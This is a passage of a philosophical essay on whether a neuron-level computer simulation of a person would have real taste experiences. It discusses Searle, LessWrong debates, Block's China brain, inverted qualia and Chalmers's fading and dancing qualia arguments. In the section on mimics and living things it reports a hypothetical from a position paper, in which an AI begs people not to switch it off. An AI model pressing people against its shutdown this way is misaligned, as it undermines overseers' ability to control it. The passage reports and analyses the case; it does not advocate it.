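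Engineers decided that in the chips running Sim-Ada, a high voltage would stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0, though they could have chosen the reverse. They also chose which numbers would stand for the bitterness of the chocolate. If Sim-Ada's taste consisted of computation, and computation existed only relative to an interpretation, then whether she tasted anything would depend on how somebody interpreted the voltages, whereas Ada's taste does not depend on how anybody interprets her neurons.

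This argument contains two objections. One is that everything computes everything. Functionalists have a good answer: if someone had typed a different letter, the wall's molecules would not have moved as WordStar requires, so the wall does not run WordStar under Chalmers's definition or Kanai and Ma's. Searle agreed that a stricter definition could avoid the result that everything computes everything.

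Searle also objects that, even under a strict definition, nothing in the physics makes a voltage a symbol. This is a serious objection to defining the mind as symbol manipulation. However, functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects, which don't depend on what anyone calls the voltages. If the engineers swapped the labels 0 and 1 throughout their manuals, each voltage would still cause the same changes. Functionalists therefore face the narrower problem of showing that the computer has real causal parts corresponding to Ada's neurons. According to integrated information theory, ordinary computers don't have such parts.

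### Milk or a song?

Some simulations only represent a process, while others also carry it out. A simulated stomach digests no food, and a simulated planet exerts no gravity on objects in the room. But a program that simulates an accountant adding 2 and 2 does add 2 and 2. When a simulated chess player moves its knight, its human opponent has to respond. If a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof, the theorem has been proved, and other mathematicians can rely on it.

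Dennett, in one of his commentaries in *The Mind's I*, distinguished concrete products such as milk from abstract ones such as proofs and songs, and asked which the mind resembled. Searle's argument works only if a taste is a concrete product, like milk.

One way to sort the examples is by what an engineer would need to add to each simulation to get the real thing. She would need water to get a wet floor from a simulated storm. She would need acid and enzymes to get digestion from a simulated stomach, and once she had them she would no longer need the computer. She needs only a screen to play against a simulated chess player, and the screen contributes nothing to the quality of the chess.

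Suppose the engineer connects Sim-Ada to a robot body with chemical sensors in its mouth. The robot eats real chocolate, asks for more and complains when someone gives it carob. It now shows all the outward effects of Ada's taste, and the engineer has added only sensors and motors, much as she added the screen. By this test, the part of tasting that recognises foods and guides behaviour belongs with chess. But the test detects only outward effects. Someone who thinks that the taste is also something felt can accept the result and say that the robot behaves as though it tasted chocolate.

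A follower of Searle can add that a simulated sum or chess move is still a real one because sums and chess moves depend on people. The shape "4" on a screen is the answer to a sum because people read it as a number, and a knight's move is a move because players follow the rules of chess. A taste can't depend on other people in this way, since Ada's chocolate would taste the same to her if she were the last person alive.

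This is a good reason not to compare tastes with sums, but some computations have effects whether or not anyone interprets them. An autopilot's calculations, for example, keep an aircraft level. Dennett suggested that if a mind's product is control of a body, that product is abstract, but it will seem concrete if we imagine pain or love as a substance the brain secretes.

Each side also has some evidence, but none of it is decisive. Every taste we know of has occurred in a living brain, as Searle's view predicts. But we would have observed the same thing if functionalism were true, because nobody has built a neuron-level copy of a human brain out of anything else. Functionalists can cite the mice that responded to light as though it were sweetness, but those mice also had living brains.

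### Two planets and a brain of spark plugs

*We are not living in a simulation*, a 2011 post on the online forum LessWrong by a user called dfranke, argues that simulating an experience does not produce the experience, just as simulating gravity does not produce gravity. The post rejects a premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, calling the premise "utterly, unsalvageably false". Bostrom assumes that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. On this assumption, neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience only through their effects on computation.

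The post defines a simulator as a physical device that helps an observer work out how a hypothetical system would behave. A perfect simulator can correctly answer any question about any point in the simulated space and time, according to some mathematical model of physics. A perfect simulator of Ada could show which of her synapses fire as the chocolate melts. The post even allows that it could report what the chocolate tastes like to her, but disputes that the device would therefore taste the chocolate itself.

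The post's first example is a universe that obeys Newton's laws and contains only two spheres the size of Jupiter, orbiting each other. The force between them is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is the gravitational constant. An ordinary PC could simulate this universe. If the spheres were a million kilometres apart, the PC would calculate a force of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ newtons. Yet it would exert no more gravity than it does when switched off. To produce that much gravity it would have to contain two enormous spheres, and then people would stop calling it a simulator. The moral that dfranke draws is that reasoning about a physical phenomenon is different from causing it.

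The post then claims that qualia are physical phenomena, so the same rule applies to them. It adds that if qualia require a soul, there is no reason to suppose that a simulator has one.

The other main example is a machine that dfranke thinks would have the right experiences if synaptic firing is all that matters. A conventional computer simulates the synapses of a human brain. A cable connects it to millions of tiny spark plugs arranged in the shape of a brain, one for each dendrite (a branch through which a neuron receives signals). The computer fires the plugs in the order it predicts the synapses would fire. On this view, the array has humanlike experiences while the plugs fire, but no experiences occur if the computer only calculates which plugs ought to fire.

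The post concedes that this particular design is probably too crude to work. It also rejects the opposite extreme, that a copy must be exact down to the smallest scale in physics. If experience depended on detail that fine, changing the room temperature by a hundredth of a degree would transform a person's state of mind.

In *All of dfranke's Comments + Replies*, dfranke describes this position as "Searle, to a zeroth approximation". But the spark plugs contain no living tissue. When dfranke asked whether such a machine would support substrate independence, another forum user replied that it would support the part worth defending, because it would show that consciousness needs no special biological material. On dfranke's view, Sim-Ada lacks the right physical events in the right arrangement, and engineers could in principle supply them without using living tissue.

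### The wrong qualia

The post allows that Sim-Ada's computer might have qualia, as might a lump of coal, but they would be qualia suited to a chip or to coal. This raises the question of how we know that we aren't simulated people with the wrong qualia. The post answers that our qualia make sense. On a scorching day we feel hot, dislike it and go indoors, and we can explain why. Someone with a computer chip's qualia might feel purple instead, and would have no idea why that made him go inside.

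This is the weakest part of the argument, and several commenters attacked it. A simulated person who had felt purple on every hot day would have learned to call that feeling "hot" and to dislike it, and he would find his behaviour sensible. When one commenter raised this possibility, dfranke replied that a simulation whose people experienced one thing and acted as though they experienced another would "go completely haywire". But a perfect simulation can't go haywire, because Sim-Ada, by stipulation, reaches for a second piece whenever Ada would and gives the same reason.

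This leads to a more serious objection. On dfranke's view, the qualia are what philosophers call epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects of their own. The cable carries signals to the spark plugs but not back, so the plugs can't affect the simulation. If someone unplugs the cable while Sim-Ada is eating the chocolate and saying how good it is, her experience stops, according to dfranke, but she still finishes her sentence.

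The reply is that a simulator can predict what an event would cause without making the event happen, just as a person can predict that a ball will fall without dropping it. So the taste can cause what Ada says, while Sim-Ada says the same words because the simulator calculated what the taste would have caused. This is consistent, and it keeps Ada's qualia from being epiphenomenal, but it also means that nothing anyone says about a taste can be evidence of having one. As a sign that qualia are not epiphenomenal, dfranke mentioned that people can compare them, for instance by saying that some other meat tastes like chicken. A commenter asked whether a simulated person could make the same comparison, and dfranke said yes, without experiencing anything. The commenter replied that, in that case, making the comparison does not require qualia.

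Other commenters challenged the analogy with gravity. One suggested comparing qualia to really good poems instead. A Shakespeare sonnet is the same sonnet in pencil, ink or skywriting smoke. It isn't a physical object like a planet, but it isn't supernatural either, and the taste of chocolate might likewise be a pattern that can occur in various materials. The post's author answered that a poem has to be in some medium before anyone can experience it, and that the medium affects the experience. A sonnet also differs from a taste in that it needs a reader, since the ink doesn't experience the poem. If Sim-Ada is only a text about tasting chocolate, the comparison with poetry gives no reason to think it contains a taste.

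The post also compares the two hemispheres of a brain to two apples. They share an abstract property, their number, but replacing the hemispheres with apples would obviously do a person no good. Why expect better results from a replacement that shares an abstract computation with the brain? One commenter answered that a replacement part has to do the same work at its connections to the rest of the body, which apples don't. This explains why the right kind of replacement would preserve Ada's behaviour, but not why it would preserve the taste. Chalmers imagines replacing her neurons one at a time to try to show that the taste would survive.

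Perhaps the most useful comment came from a writer who thought experience was more like multiplying 1234 by 5678 than like Jupiter's gravity, and admitted that other people found this absurd. The writer offered no new argument, but said comparisons would only push people's intuitions one way or the other until someone could explain how a brain produces experience, whether through its physical or its computational properties.

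### Wet from the inside

Searle and dfranke look for the simulated rain and gravity in the room where the computer stands, which Hofstadter thought was the wrong place to look. In Hofstadter (1981), *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Chris, who studies physics, insists that it will never be really wet, however wet it seems to simulated people, and that simulated winds will never tear a computer apart. Sandy, a philosophy student, says that Chris is confusing levels. For Sandy, the flood consists of changes in the computer's memory, where links between coded structures break and the values of variables change drastically, and seeing it takes "computational glasses".

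Chris objects that anything could count as a hurricane if viewed through suitable glasses. Sandy replies that people recognise hurricanes by their effects, and that hurricanes have no hidden essence. This reply is incomplete without the restriction that ruled out Searle's wall. The glasses must reveal causes and effects that are really in the machine rather than project them onto it.

Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, grants that a program that prints accurate descriptions of a hurricane will not get anyone wet, and that one that prints accurate descriptions of pain is not in pain. He thinks building a robot that has pain is a more interesting challenge. He concludes that nobody could do that either, but his reason does not support Searle. Dennett thinks our everyday beliefs about pain contradict one another, so nothing could satisfy all of them, and we will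 have to give some of them up to form a theory of pain. If the same is true of taste, the question about Sim-Ada may have no answer until we decide which of our beliefs about taste to keep.

A commenter on *We are not living in a simulation* made the reply from levels symmetrical by describing a "parent" universe and a "child" universe, each with gravity that acts only within it. Gravity in the game SimCity does not pull on the player, and turning the computer upside down does not make the city's residents fall into the sky. The post's author had asked where simulated gravity is located, expecting the answer to be either at the computer or nowhere. The commenter answered that the force holding down one resident is on Oak Street, between the park and the corporate tower.

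Somebody else doubted that SimCity contains gravity at all. A game can keep its characters on the ground without calculating any force. The objection does not apply to a detailed physical simulation, but drawing rain on a screen is still easier than simulating it.

On this view, simulated rain wets simulated ground. Sim-Ada is inside the simulation with her chocolate, so someone outside it can't find out whether the chocolate is sweet by tasting the computer.

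In the same discussion, one commenter had added a moon to the two-planet universe and argued that the pull of the spheres was real from the moon's point of view. Another replied that this assumes the moon has a point of view, which is what was in dispute. The first commenter agreed that "point of view" had only been a manner of speaking, but then had trouble explaining without it why the simulated pull was real.

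This hardly matters for a moon, because gravity pulls on real moons even though they have no point of view. But someone has to experience a taste for it to be a taste. Saying that Sim-Ada is "inside" with the chocolate may be like saying that Sherlock Holmes is inside 221B Baker Street with his pipe, which is true in the stories even though no one smells any tobacco.

The critic who used the moon example noted that a few numbers and equations fix the moon's path completely, and that someone could write them on paper or work them out in their head. The critic asked whether, if a simulation has its own point of view, the sheet of paper has one too, and whether the equations have one even if nobody writes them down. The other commenter tried to answer this by appealing to causes. If someone imagines a leprechaun throwing a ball into the air, and then imagines the ball staying up, they have not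 created a world without gravity, because the first thought does not cause the second in the way that a throw causes a flight. In a running simulation, each state does cause the next.

Sim-Ada does differ from Sherlock Holmes, because her later states depend on what she eats. Conan Doyle's sentences do not cause one another, so if he had given Holmes a bar of chocolate in chapter one, chapter two would not have changed by itself. But a simulated storm also has causes of this kind, so they are not enough to show that there is a subject inside. The reply from levels does succeed against the original example, because both sides expect the computer room to be dry, and so its dryness is no evidence that Sim-Ada tastes nothing.

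In a later LessWrong post, Tiago de Vassal objects even to talk of two universes. On this view, a simulation only lets an observer see how a system develops over time. It does not create the system, so changing the simulation does not affect that system. If the engineers delete Sim-Ada's chocolate in mid-bite, the real Ada keeps hers. Whether anyone else loses a taste of chocolate depends on whether the machine was a second taster or only a way to learn about the first.

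### Mimics and living things

More recent versions of the dispute concern chatbots rather than hurricanes. In the position paper *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine an AI that begs people not to switch it off. The only plug can power either the AI or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks, who can't speak. They would save the baby, and they hold that switching off the AI harms nobody because it can be at most a "functional mimic".

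Searle accepted that the physical world produces minds and asked what kind of machinery could do it. Bekkers and Ciaunica instead prefer a view they call biological idealism, in which experience is fundamental and the physical world is how it appears from outside. They describe substrate independence as a debatable metaphysical hypothesis, not a scientific fact, and trace it to the idea that mind emerges from mindless matter. They compare an individual subject to a whirlpool in an ocean, which from outside looks like a living body that keeps itself going. In their view, a machine without a metabolism is therefore not a subject, regardless of what it outputs about itself.

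On this view, a simulation can no more produce the taste of chocolate than it can produce milk. Sim-Ada might have a simulated metabolism, but Bekkers and Ciaunica could treat it as Searle treats simulated rain, which makes nothing wet. A functionalist would again reply that it is a metabolism at her level.

Their case against functionalism depends on their wider philosophy. They acknowledge that empirical data alone cannot decide between physicalism and idealism, and they choose idealism because they find it more coherent and economical. They offer no experiment that counts against Sim-Ada to a reader who finds physicalism more economical. Kanai and Ma, writing in the same year, remain closer to functionalism. They think whether Sim-Ada is a mimic depends on facts about the machine that engineers could investigate.

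The paper also uses "consciousness" in an unusual way. Bekkers and Ciaunica distinguish what an experience feels like from the underlying process of living through something as an organism, and they call only the second "consciousness". For example, a patient who loses a toe under anaesthetic lives through the loss without feeling it. In this sense, a person in dreamless sleep is conscious, although she tastes nothing. So even if Sim-Ada is not conscious in their sense, that does not show that her chocolate has no taste.

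They anticipate the suggestion that a machine might have feelings without being alive, and reply that we could not relate such feelings to ours and would need a different word for them. We could adopt a different word for whatever Sim-Ada has when she eats her chocolate, but we still wouldn't know whether she experiences anything.

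## If the functions match exactly, must the taste match?

Comparing a taste with a storm or a poem did not settle whether Sim-Ada tastes anything. Philosophers have also tackled the question more directly, by holding fixed everything about how Ada works and asking whether her taste could still be missing or different. A system that works as she does would have absent qualia if it tasted nothing, and inverted qualia if it tasted something else.

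### A nation of neurons

The best-known case of absent qualia comes from the American philosopher Ned Block. He imagines persuading the government of China to have its people realise a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens exchange signals by radio, each following a few simple instructions, and together they control an artificial body. If they reproduced Ada's organisation, the body would chew a piece of chocolate and praise it. In an extract reprinted as *The China Brain*, Block says there is "prima facie doubt" whether such a system has any felt qualities, meaning doubt that stands unless someone gives a reason to dismiss it. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

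Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people are far too few. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports that they tried to show the job needs at least 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ participants, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is unclear how far to trust an intuition about it. The figure is so large because Block gave each person one entry in a table of everything the whole mind might do next. If each person instead stood in for one of Ada's neurons, 86 billion would be enough, roughly ten times the number of people alive.

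Chalmers answers Block as functionalists answer the beer-can objection, by arguing that a brain seems an equally unlikely place for a taste. This reply weakens Block's objection but gives no reason to think that the nation tastes anything. Chalmers calls the result a stand-off and designed two further thought experiments to resolve it.

### Trading chocolate for vanilla

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* traces the usual inversion story, in which colours are swapped, to John Locke. For a version with taste, suppose that chocolate gives Sim-Ada the taste Ada gets from vanilla, and vanilla gives her the taste Ada gets from chocolate. Sim-Ada would still use the same words as Ada, so what she said would not reveal the swap.

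Sim-Ada's comparisons between foods might reveal that her tastes were swapped. Suppose Ada rates how alike two foods taste, from 0 (nothing in common) to 10 (no difference). The numbers below are invented. The last column shows the ratings Sim-Ada would give if her tastes were swapped and she judged by how alike the foods tasted to her.

| Foods compared | Ada | Sim-Ada, with chocolate and vanilla swapped |
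|---|---|---|
| Chocolate and coffee | 8 | 4 |
| Chocolate and vanilla | 6 | 6 |
| Chocolate and lemon | 2 | 5 |
| Coffee and vanilla | 4 | 8 |
| Coffee and lemon | 3 | 3 |
| Vanilla and lemon | 5 | 2 |

When Sim-Ada compares chocolate with coffee, she is comparing Ada's vanilla taste with coffee, so she answers 4 where Ada answers 8. Four of the six ratings change. An experimenter could discover the swap with a questionnaire, so Sim-Ada would not even be behaviourally equivalent to Ada.

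Each of the 23 possible reshuffles of these four tastes changes at least four of Ada's six ratings, because the ratings are all different.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* credits Harrison with first raising this kind of problem for colour, in 1967. In an example from Oxford University Press's *Essay 5.2 The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"*, someone with inverted colours would see light green where others see pink. Pink is a distinct colour with some special properties and light green is not, so the person's responses to pink might reveal the inversion. The notes add that an inversion counts as detectable if it makes any difference to what someone is disposed to do, even a difference too subtle for anybody to find.

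The questionnaire cannot detect a symmetrical swap of tastes. Imagine a taster who rates chocolate with coffee and vanilla with lemon at 7, and chocolate with lemon and coffee with vanilla at 4, while her other two ratings are the same as Ada's. Swapping chocolate with vanilla and coffee with lemon would leave all six of her ratings unchanged. Real tastes probably have few such symmetries, because each new food adds more ratings that have to match, and tastes also differ in what they make people do. Bitterness can cause gagging, for example, and a swap that gave Sim-Ada a sweet taste whenever she gagged would be hard to call symmetrical. Some philosophers therefore doubt that undetectable inversion is possible for any sense except perhaps sight.

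Alien tastes are harder to rule out. Every food might give Sim-Ada a taste that no human has ever had, while her chocolate and coffee taste as similar to each other as Ada's do. Testing more foods would not help, because the ratings record only how tastes relate to one another, and those relations would be the same for both.

Finally, Sim-Ada might have no tastes at all. Her simulated neurons would compute an 8 for chocolate and coffee, and she would say "eight".

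The table also relies on the assumption that people's ratings follow how foods taste to them. Someone could deny this and claim that Sim-Ada has the crude chocolate-for-vanilla swap but still gives all of Ada's answers. Sim-Ada would then say that chocolate tastes a lot like coffee while experiencing two tastes that are not much alike. Chalmers's arguments depend on how odd such a mistake would be.

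### A law of nature

Chalmers argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail, has qualitatively identical experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. On this view, if Ada tastes chocolate, anything that matches her neuron for neuron and is in the corresponding state has exactly the same taste experience.

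Chalmers offers this as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. People can describe a silicon copy of Ada that tastes nothing without contradicting themselves, but that doesn't refute the law, just as describing a universe without relativity doesn't refute Einstein. The paper *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* imagines a stranger case, a physical duplicate of its author who once, while complaining of pain, has the qualia of intense pleasure and notices nothing unusual. Chalmers could grant that this is conceivable and still deny that the laws of our world allow it. Sydney Shoemaker's reply to Block, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, makes a stronger claim, as its title indicates.

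Chalmers says his arguments can't establish that stronger conclusion, because the situations he finds implausible are still coherent, and because the arguments start from the fact that Ada has experiences, which we don't know by logic alone. His view, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, is that organisation fixes the taste, whether or not the taste is anything more than organisation. Even someone who thinks tastes are non-physical properties could accept this.

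He does not claim to have proved the principle. He thinks people can still believe in absent or inverted qualia, but only by accepting consequences they will find hard to believe.

### One neuron at a time

The fading qualia argument starts from the opponent's assumption that a silicon copy of Ada would taste nothing. In principle, surgeons could gradually turn Ada into that copy while she eats.

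The surgeons begin by replacing a single neuron with a chip. Sensors on the chip pick up electrical signals and chemicals from neighbouring cells. The chip computes how the neuron would have responded, and other devices send on the right signals and chemicals. When the surgeons replace the neuron next to it, they can connect the two chips directly and leave out the chemistry between them. The patch of silicon grows, with chemicals needed only around its edge, until no neurons remain. If other cells in the brain matter, such as the glia that surround neurons, the surgeons replace those too. Ada stays functionally equivalent to her original self at every stage, so she keeps saying the chocolate is rich and bitter.

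She had a taste at the start and, by hypothesis, has none at the end. Either it vanished all at once or it faded.

If the taste vanished all at once, then replacing one neuron with a chip removed a vivid taste of chocolate, and the surgeons could turn the taste on and off by swapping the two back and forth. They could also replace that neuron a little at a time, in which case replacing a few molecules would be enough to remove the taste. Chalmers says that no known law of nature contains such a sudden break, and that the point where it occurred would be arbitrary.

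If the taste faded, there was a stage at which Ada was conscious but tasted very little. Perhaps it was like eating chocolate with a heavy cold, and she could no longer experience any difference between dark and milk. But she still called it rich, could tell dark from milk and, in so far as beliefs depend on how a brain works, believed that she was enjoying the full taste. Chalmers asks readers to find it implausible that a conscious, rational person whose mind functions properly could be systematically mistaken about what she is experiencing and unable to discover it. When experience fades in ordinary life, something else changes too. People with colds complain that their food is bland, and people who are falling asleep stop commenting on it.

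If the taste neither vanishes nor fades, it is still there after silicon replaces the last neuron, so the copy tastes chocolate.

Searle had imagined the patient's experience differently. As the chips go in, she notices that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. In the same way, Ada might be appalled by how bland the chocolate is while hearing herself praise it. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in her head for this horror to occur. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was content, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the horror is in the chips.

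Some real people are badly wrong about their experience, such as patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Ada's works perfectly. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's objection that this begs the question. If Ada judges a faint taste to be rich, her introspection is failing, and that seems naturally described as a malfunction. Only someone who already assumes that her functional organisation settles whether she is working properly can say that nothing is wrong with her. Mogensen thinks the objection exposes a real gap, but he would not be surprised if somebody repaired it, because Ada's situation seems bizarre however we describe it.

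The rule that healthy, rational people are roughly right about their experiences also has less support than it seems to. We find out that people are wrong about an experience when they contradict themselves, fail a test or bump into furniture. We would never have noticed a mistake that made no difference to how anyone functioned, so knowing of no such mistakes is weak evidence that they don't happen.

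### A switch in mid-bite

Even if fading is impossible, Ada's silicon copy might taste vanilla where Ada tastes chocolate. As the chips went in, her chocolate taste could gradually turn into a vanilla one that was just as vivid and finely graded. She would still be right when she called it rich, so the fading argument doesn't rule this out. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second argument, dancing qualia.

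1. Suppose that Ada tastes chocolate and her silicon copy, with the same functional organisation, tastes vanilla.
2. Consider the stages at which 10 per cent of the brain is silicon, then 20 per cent, and so on. Chocolate and vanilla are too different to be linked by ten changes that are each too small to notice. At least two neighbouring stages must therefore have noticeably different tastes.
3. These two stages differ only in one circuit, which makes up no more than a tenth of the brain. For simplicity, let the first stage be Ada as she is now, and let the second taste of vanilla.
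4. Surgeons build the silicon version of that circuit and install it in Ada's head as a backup. It keeps in step with the neural circuit, and a switch decides which of them affects the rest of her brain.
5. Someone flips the switch while Ada is eating. She is now just like the second stage, apart from a disconnected piece of tissue, so the taste in her mouth turns from chocolate to vanilla. When the switch goes back, so does the taste.
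6. Both circuits do the same job, so the rest of her brain carries on as it would have done anyway. She does not stop chewing, look puzzled or think that anything has happened.

The argument depends on the reader finding it implausible that a rational person paying full attention to a taste could be unable to notice it changing completely and repeatedly. Illusionists, who think experiences only seem to have felt qualities, would say there was no felt quality to change.

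Chalmers adds that if tastes depend on materials as well as organisation, they could be changing unnoticed in everyone. The molecules in Ada's neurons move and change all the time while the neurons keep doing their jobs. The taste of her chocolate might be switching to vanilla and back during an ordinary bite without her noticing. We dismiss this idea because we assume that people notice large changes in their experience, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

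Building the switch would not help settle the question. Ada would report a steady taste of chocolate, and Chalmers thinks it would be hard to seriously dispute her report. But people who believe in dancing qualia predict the same report, so it could not be evidence against their view.

Chalmers admits that the argument has some loopholes. It does not rule out differences too small to notice, such as the difference between chocolate with 70 and 71 per cent cocoa, or changes in tastes that Ada is ignoring. It also can't be used directly on a copy that runs much faster or slower than she does, because the two circuits would not work together, although the surgeons could first slow Ada down to match. He regards these exceptions as possible but arbitrary, since there seems to be no reason why the laws of nature would allow chocolate to turn into vanilla only when nobody was paying attention.

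Chalmers once thought his dancing qualia argument was stronger than his fading qualia argument, even against absent qualia. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now prefers the fading qualia argument.

### A change that nobody experiences

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) make the most direct attack on Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. They accept all of his background assumptions and agree that it would be very hard to believe someone could experience dancing qualia without reporting it. But they deny that he has described such a person.

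Van Heuveln and colleagues distinguish a change of experience from an experience of change. Suppose Ada eats chocolate and then leaves the table, and another woman sits down in her chair and eats vanilla ice cream. The taste experienced in that chair has changed, but neither woman has experienced a change. The switch case also involves two physical systems. Ada's brain with the neural circuit tastes chocolate, and Ada's brain with the silicon circuit tastes vanilla. Van Heuveln and colleagues say Chalmers concludes without argument that somebody should notice the difference between these experiences.

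They leave open whether there are two people, because the answer depends on whether we identify people by their material or by their organisation, and either choice would decide the dispute in advance. They ask only whether the system the switch has just connected experiences any change, and argue that it doesn't.

One of their reasons concerns memory. To notice a change, Ada has to compare the present taste with the one she remembers. Van Heuveln and colleagues think that her brain reconstructs the earlier taste, using some of the mechanisms that produced the original experience, rather than storing a sample she could compare with the new one. After the switch, those mechanisms include the silicon circuit, so she both tastes and remembers vanilla, and as far as she can tell the flavour has always been the same. The engineers who gave Sim-Ada too little sensitivity to bitterness had a similar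 problem, because she remembered bitterness as weakly as she tasted it.

Van Heuveln and colleagues' other reason comes from a more extreme switch, which instantly destroys Ada's whole brain and replaces it with a silicon copy. The new brain would be exactly the same if the old one had never existed, so its owner can't experience the difference between them. They hold that the original switch doesn't differ from this one in any way that matters.

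Chalmers answers the extreme version by limiting the replacement to about a tenth of the brain. He does this because he accepts that replacing half of it might create a new person, and it would not be surprising if a new person noticed no change. When nine-tenths of Ada's brain is unchanged, it is much less natural to think that a new person has replaced her.

The argument from memory is stronger, but it depends on where the mechanisms of memory are. If some of the mechanisms that reconstruct the taste lie outside the switched circuit, Ada could remember chocolate while tasting vanilla and still find no difference between them, which would be the absurd result Chalmers wanted. If they all lie inside the circuit, she is still wrong to believe that the mouthful has tasted the same from beginning to end, but a mistake about the past is less shocking than a mistake about the taste she has now.

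So the objection makes dancing qualia easier to believe in than Chalmers allowed. It doesn't do the same for fading qualia, because there Ada misjudges the taste in her mouth at that moment, and no comparison with the past is needed.

### Bronze into gold

Chalmers said that a sudden disappearance would break the pattern of known laws. Mogensen discusses an attempt by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) to make one look natural. They let the vividness of an experience, H, change over time according to

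dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. With L at 0, it can stay at 1. As L falls, this steady value drops slowly to about 0.71, which it reaches when L is −0.25. Below that, the only steady value left is zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore extinguish a taste that was still quite vivid.

Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness follows this equation. Besides, H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. However quick the collapse, Ada would have the faded taste that the proposal was supposed to avoid while it lasts.

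His own solution is that it can be vague whether someone is having an experience. If admirers replace a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time, at some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if tasting chocolate is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O, then replacing Ada's neurons with chips leaves the pattern unchanged but makes it gradually less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether she has the full taste she started with, but she does not have a fainter or different taste instead. On this view, nobody is definitely conscious and also wrong about what she is experiencing, and no single chip definitely ends the taste.

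Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries we can't discover. On their view, one particular chip ends the taste. Mogensen offers them a comparison with handwriting. If someone writes "the chocolate is very bitter" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades but its meaning stays the same until no sentence is left. An experience might also deteriorate in this way while still presenting the chocolate as fully bitter.

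This solution has to work for any order of replacement, and the surgeons could start with the neurons that process taste. If they replaced all of those and no others, a biological theorist might expect Ada to lose the experience of taste but keep her other experiences. She would then be conscious and badly mistaken, as Chalmers said. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes a form of holism in which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. As long as the activity in Ada's head as a whole still counts as brain activity, she has the whole experience, including the taste.

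A biological theorist who gives this reply must therefore accept that silicon can replace a taste area in a mostly living brain without any loss of taste. This is a considerable concession, but it doesn't extend to a brain made entirely of silicon.

Holism is controversial, but rejecting it may not save the fading argument. One reason to reject it comes from theories such as Victor Lamme's, which hold that activity in one region at the back of the brain can be a visual experience by itself. The person may be unable to report that experience. If so, healthy people can have experiences they can't judge accurately, and Chalmers's rule fails in ordinary brains. Chalmers accepts holism, with some reservations.

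He does not accept that it could be vague whether someone is conscious. Many philosophers agree, and it is hard to imagine being a borderline case. But Mogensen points out that brains evolved in small steps from organisms without them, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would also be surprising. Mogensen's argument gives someone who already believes, for biological reasons, that the silicon copy tastes nothing a consistent account of the stages in between. It does not show that this belief is true.

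### Can a chip do a neuron's work?

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that the surgeons can replace part of Ada's brain without altering how the rest of it works. According to Mogensen, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao raise the possibility that only something with neurons and similar cells could have a brain's functional organisation.

Besides firing, some neurons release neuropeptides, the long-range chemical signals missing from the simulated fly brain. A chip that replaced such a neuron would need a supply of the right molecules and a way to release them. The surgeons would also have to be careful about removing the chemical signals between neighbouring chips, because living cells nearby might have been responding to them.

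Chalmers thinks practical difficulties of this sort do not affect the principle. If silicon can't do what neurons do, no silicon system has Ada's organisation, and a principle about systems that share her organisation remains true. But it would no longer apply to Sim-Ada. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers assumes that a functional copy is possible so that he can ask whether it would be conscious, and he acknowledges that this assumption is substantive.

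Chalmers's argument about Sim-Ada relies on the half-silicon Ada, who might be impossible to build even if Sim-Ada is possible. A chip in a living brain has to exchange real molecules with real cells, whereas a fully simulated brain needs only simulated molecules. Chalmers answers that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those pairs.

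A computer would not match Ada exactly either, because quantities in the brain vary continuously and a digital machine rounds them off. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so nothing important can depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage. A good simulation might not say exactly what Ada says about a given piece of chocolate, but it would say something she could have said if the noise in her brain had been slightly different.

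### From chips to a program

The surgeons have so far produced a brain with one chip for each neuron, connected as Ada's neurons were. Sim-Ada, however, is a program. In the simplest case, a single processor updates a long list of numbers that stand for neurons, one after another. Even if the brain of chips tastes chocolate, we need a further argument to show that the program does.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers describes a way to move a brain's processing into a computer gradually. Tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn how they behave and then replace them, sending the calculations by radio to a computer. Once every neuron has been replaced, all the processing happens in the computer. He again argues that the taste would neither vanish nor fade along the way.

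The other way uses little demons instead of chips. Each demon does the work of one neuron and records its state on a slip of paper. Neighbouring demons then combine their jobs, so that one looks after two slips, then four, until a single demon is running between 86 billion slips and updating them all. The demons start out much like Block's nation, and the last one is like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers holds that if the causal organisation survives each merger, the taste must survive too, because otherwise some half-merged system would be enthusiastic about a chocolate it could barely taste. As in the usual reply to Searle, the taste would belong to the whole system and not to the demon. In a computer, the processor corresponds to the demon and the memory to the slips.

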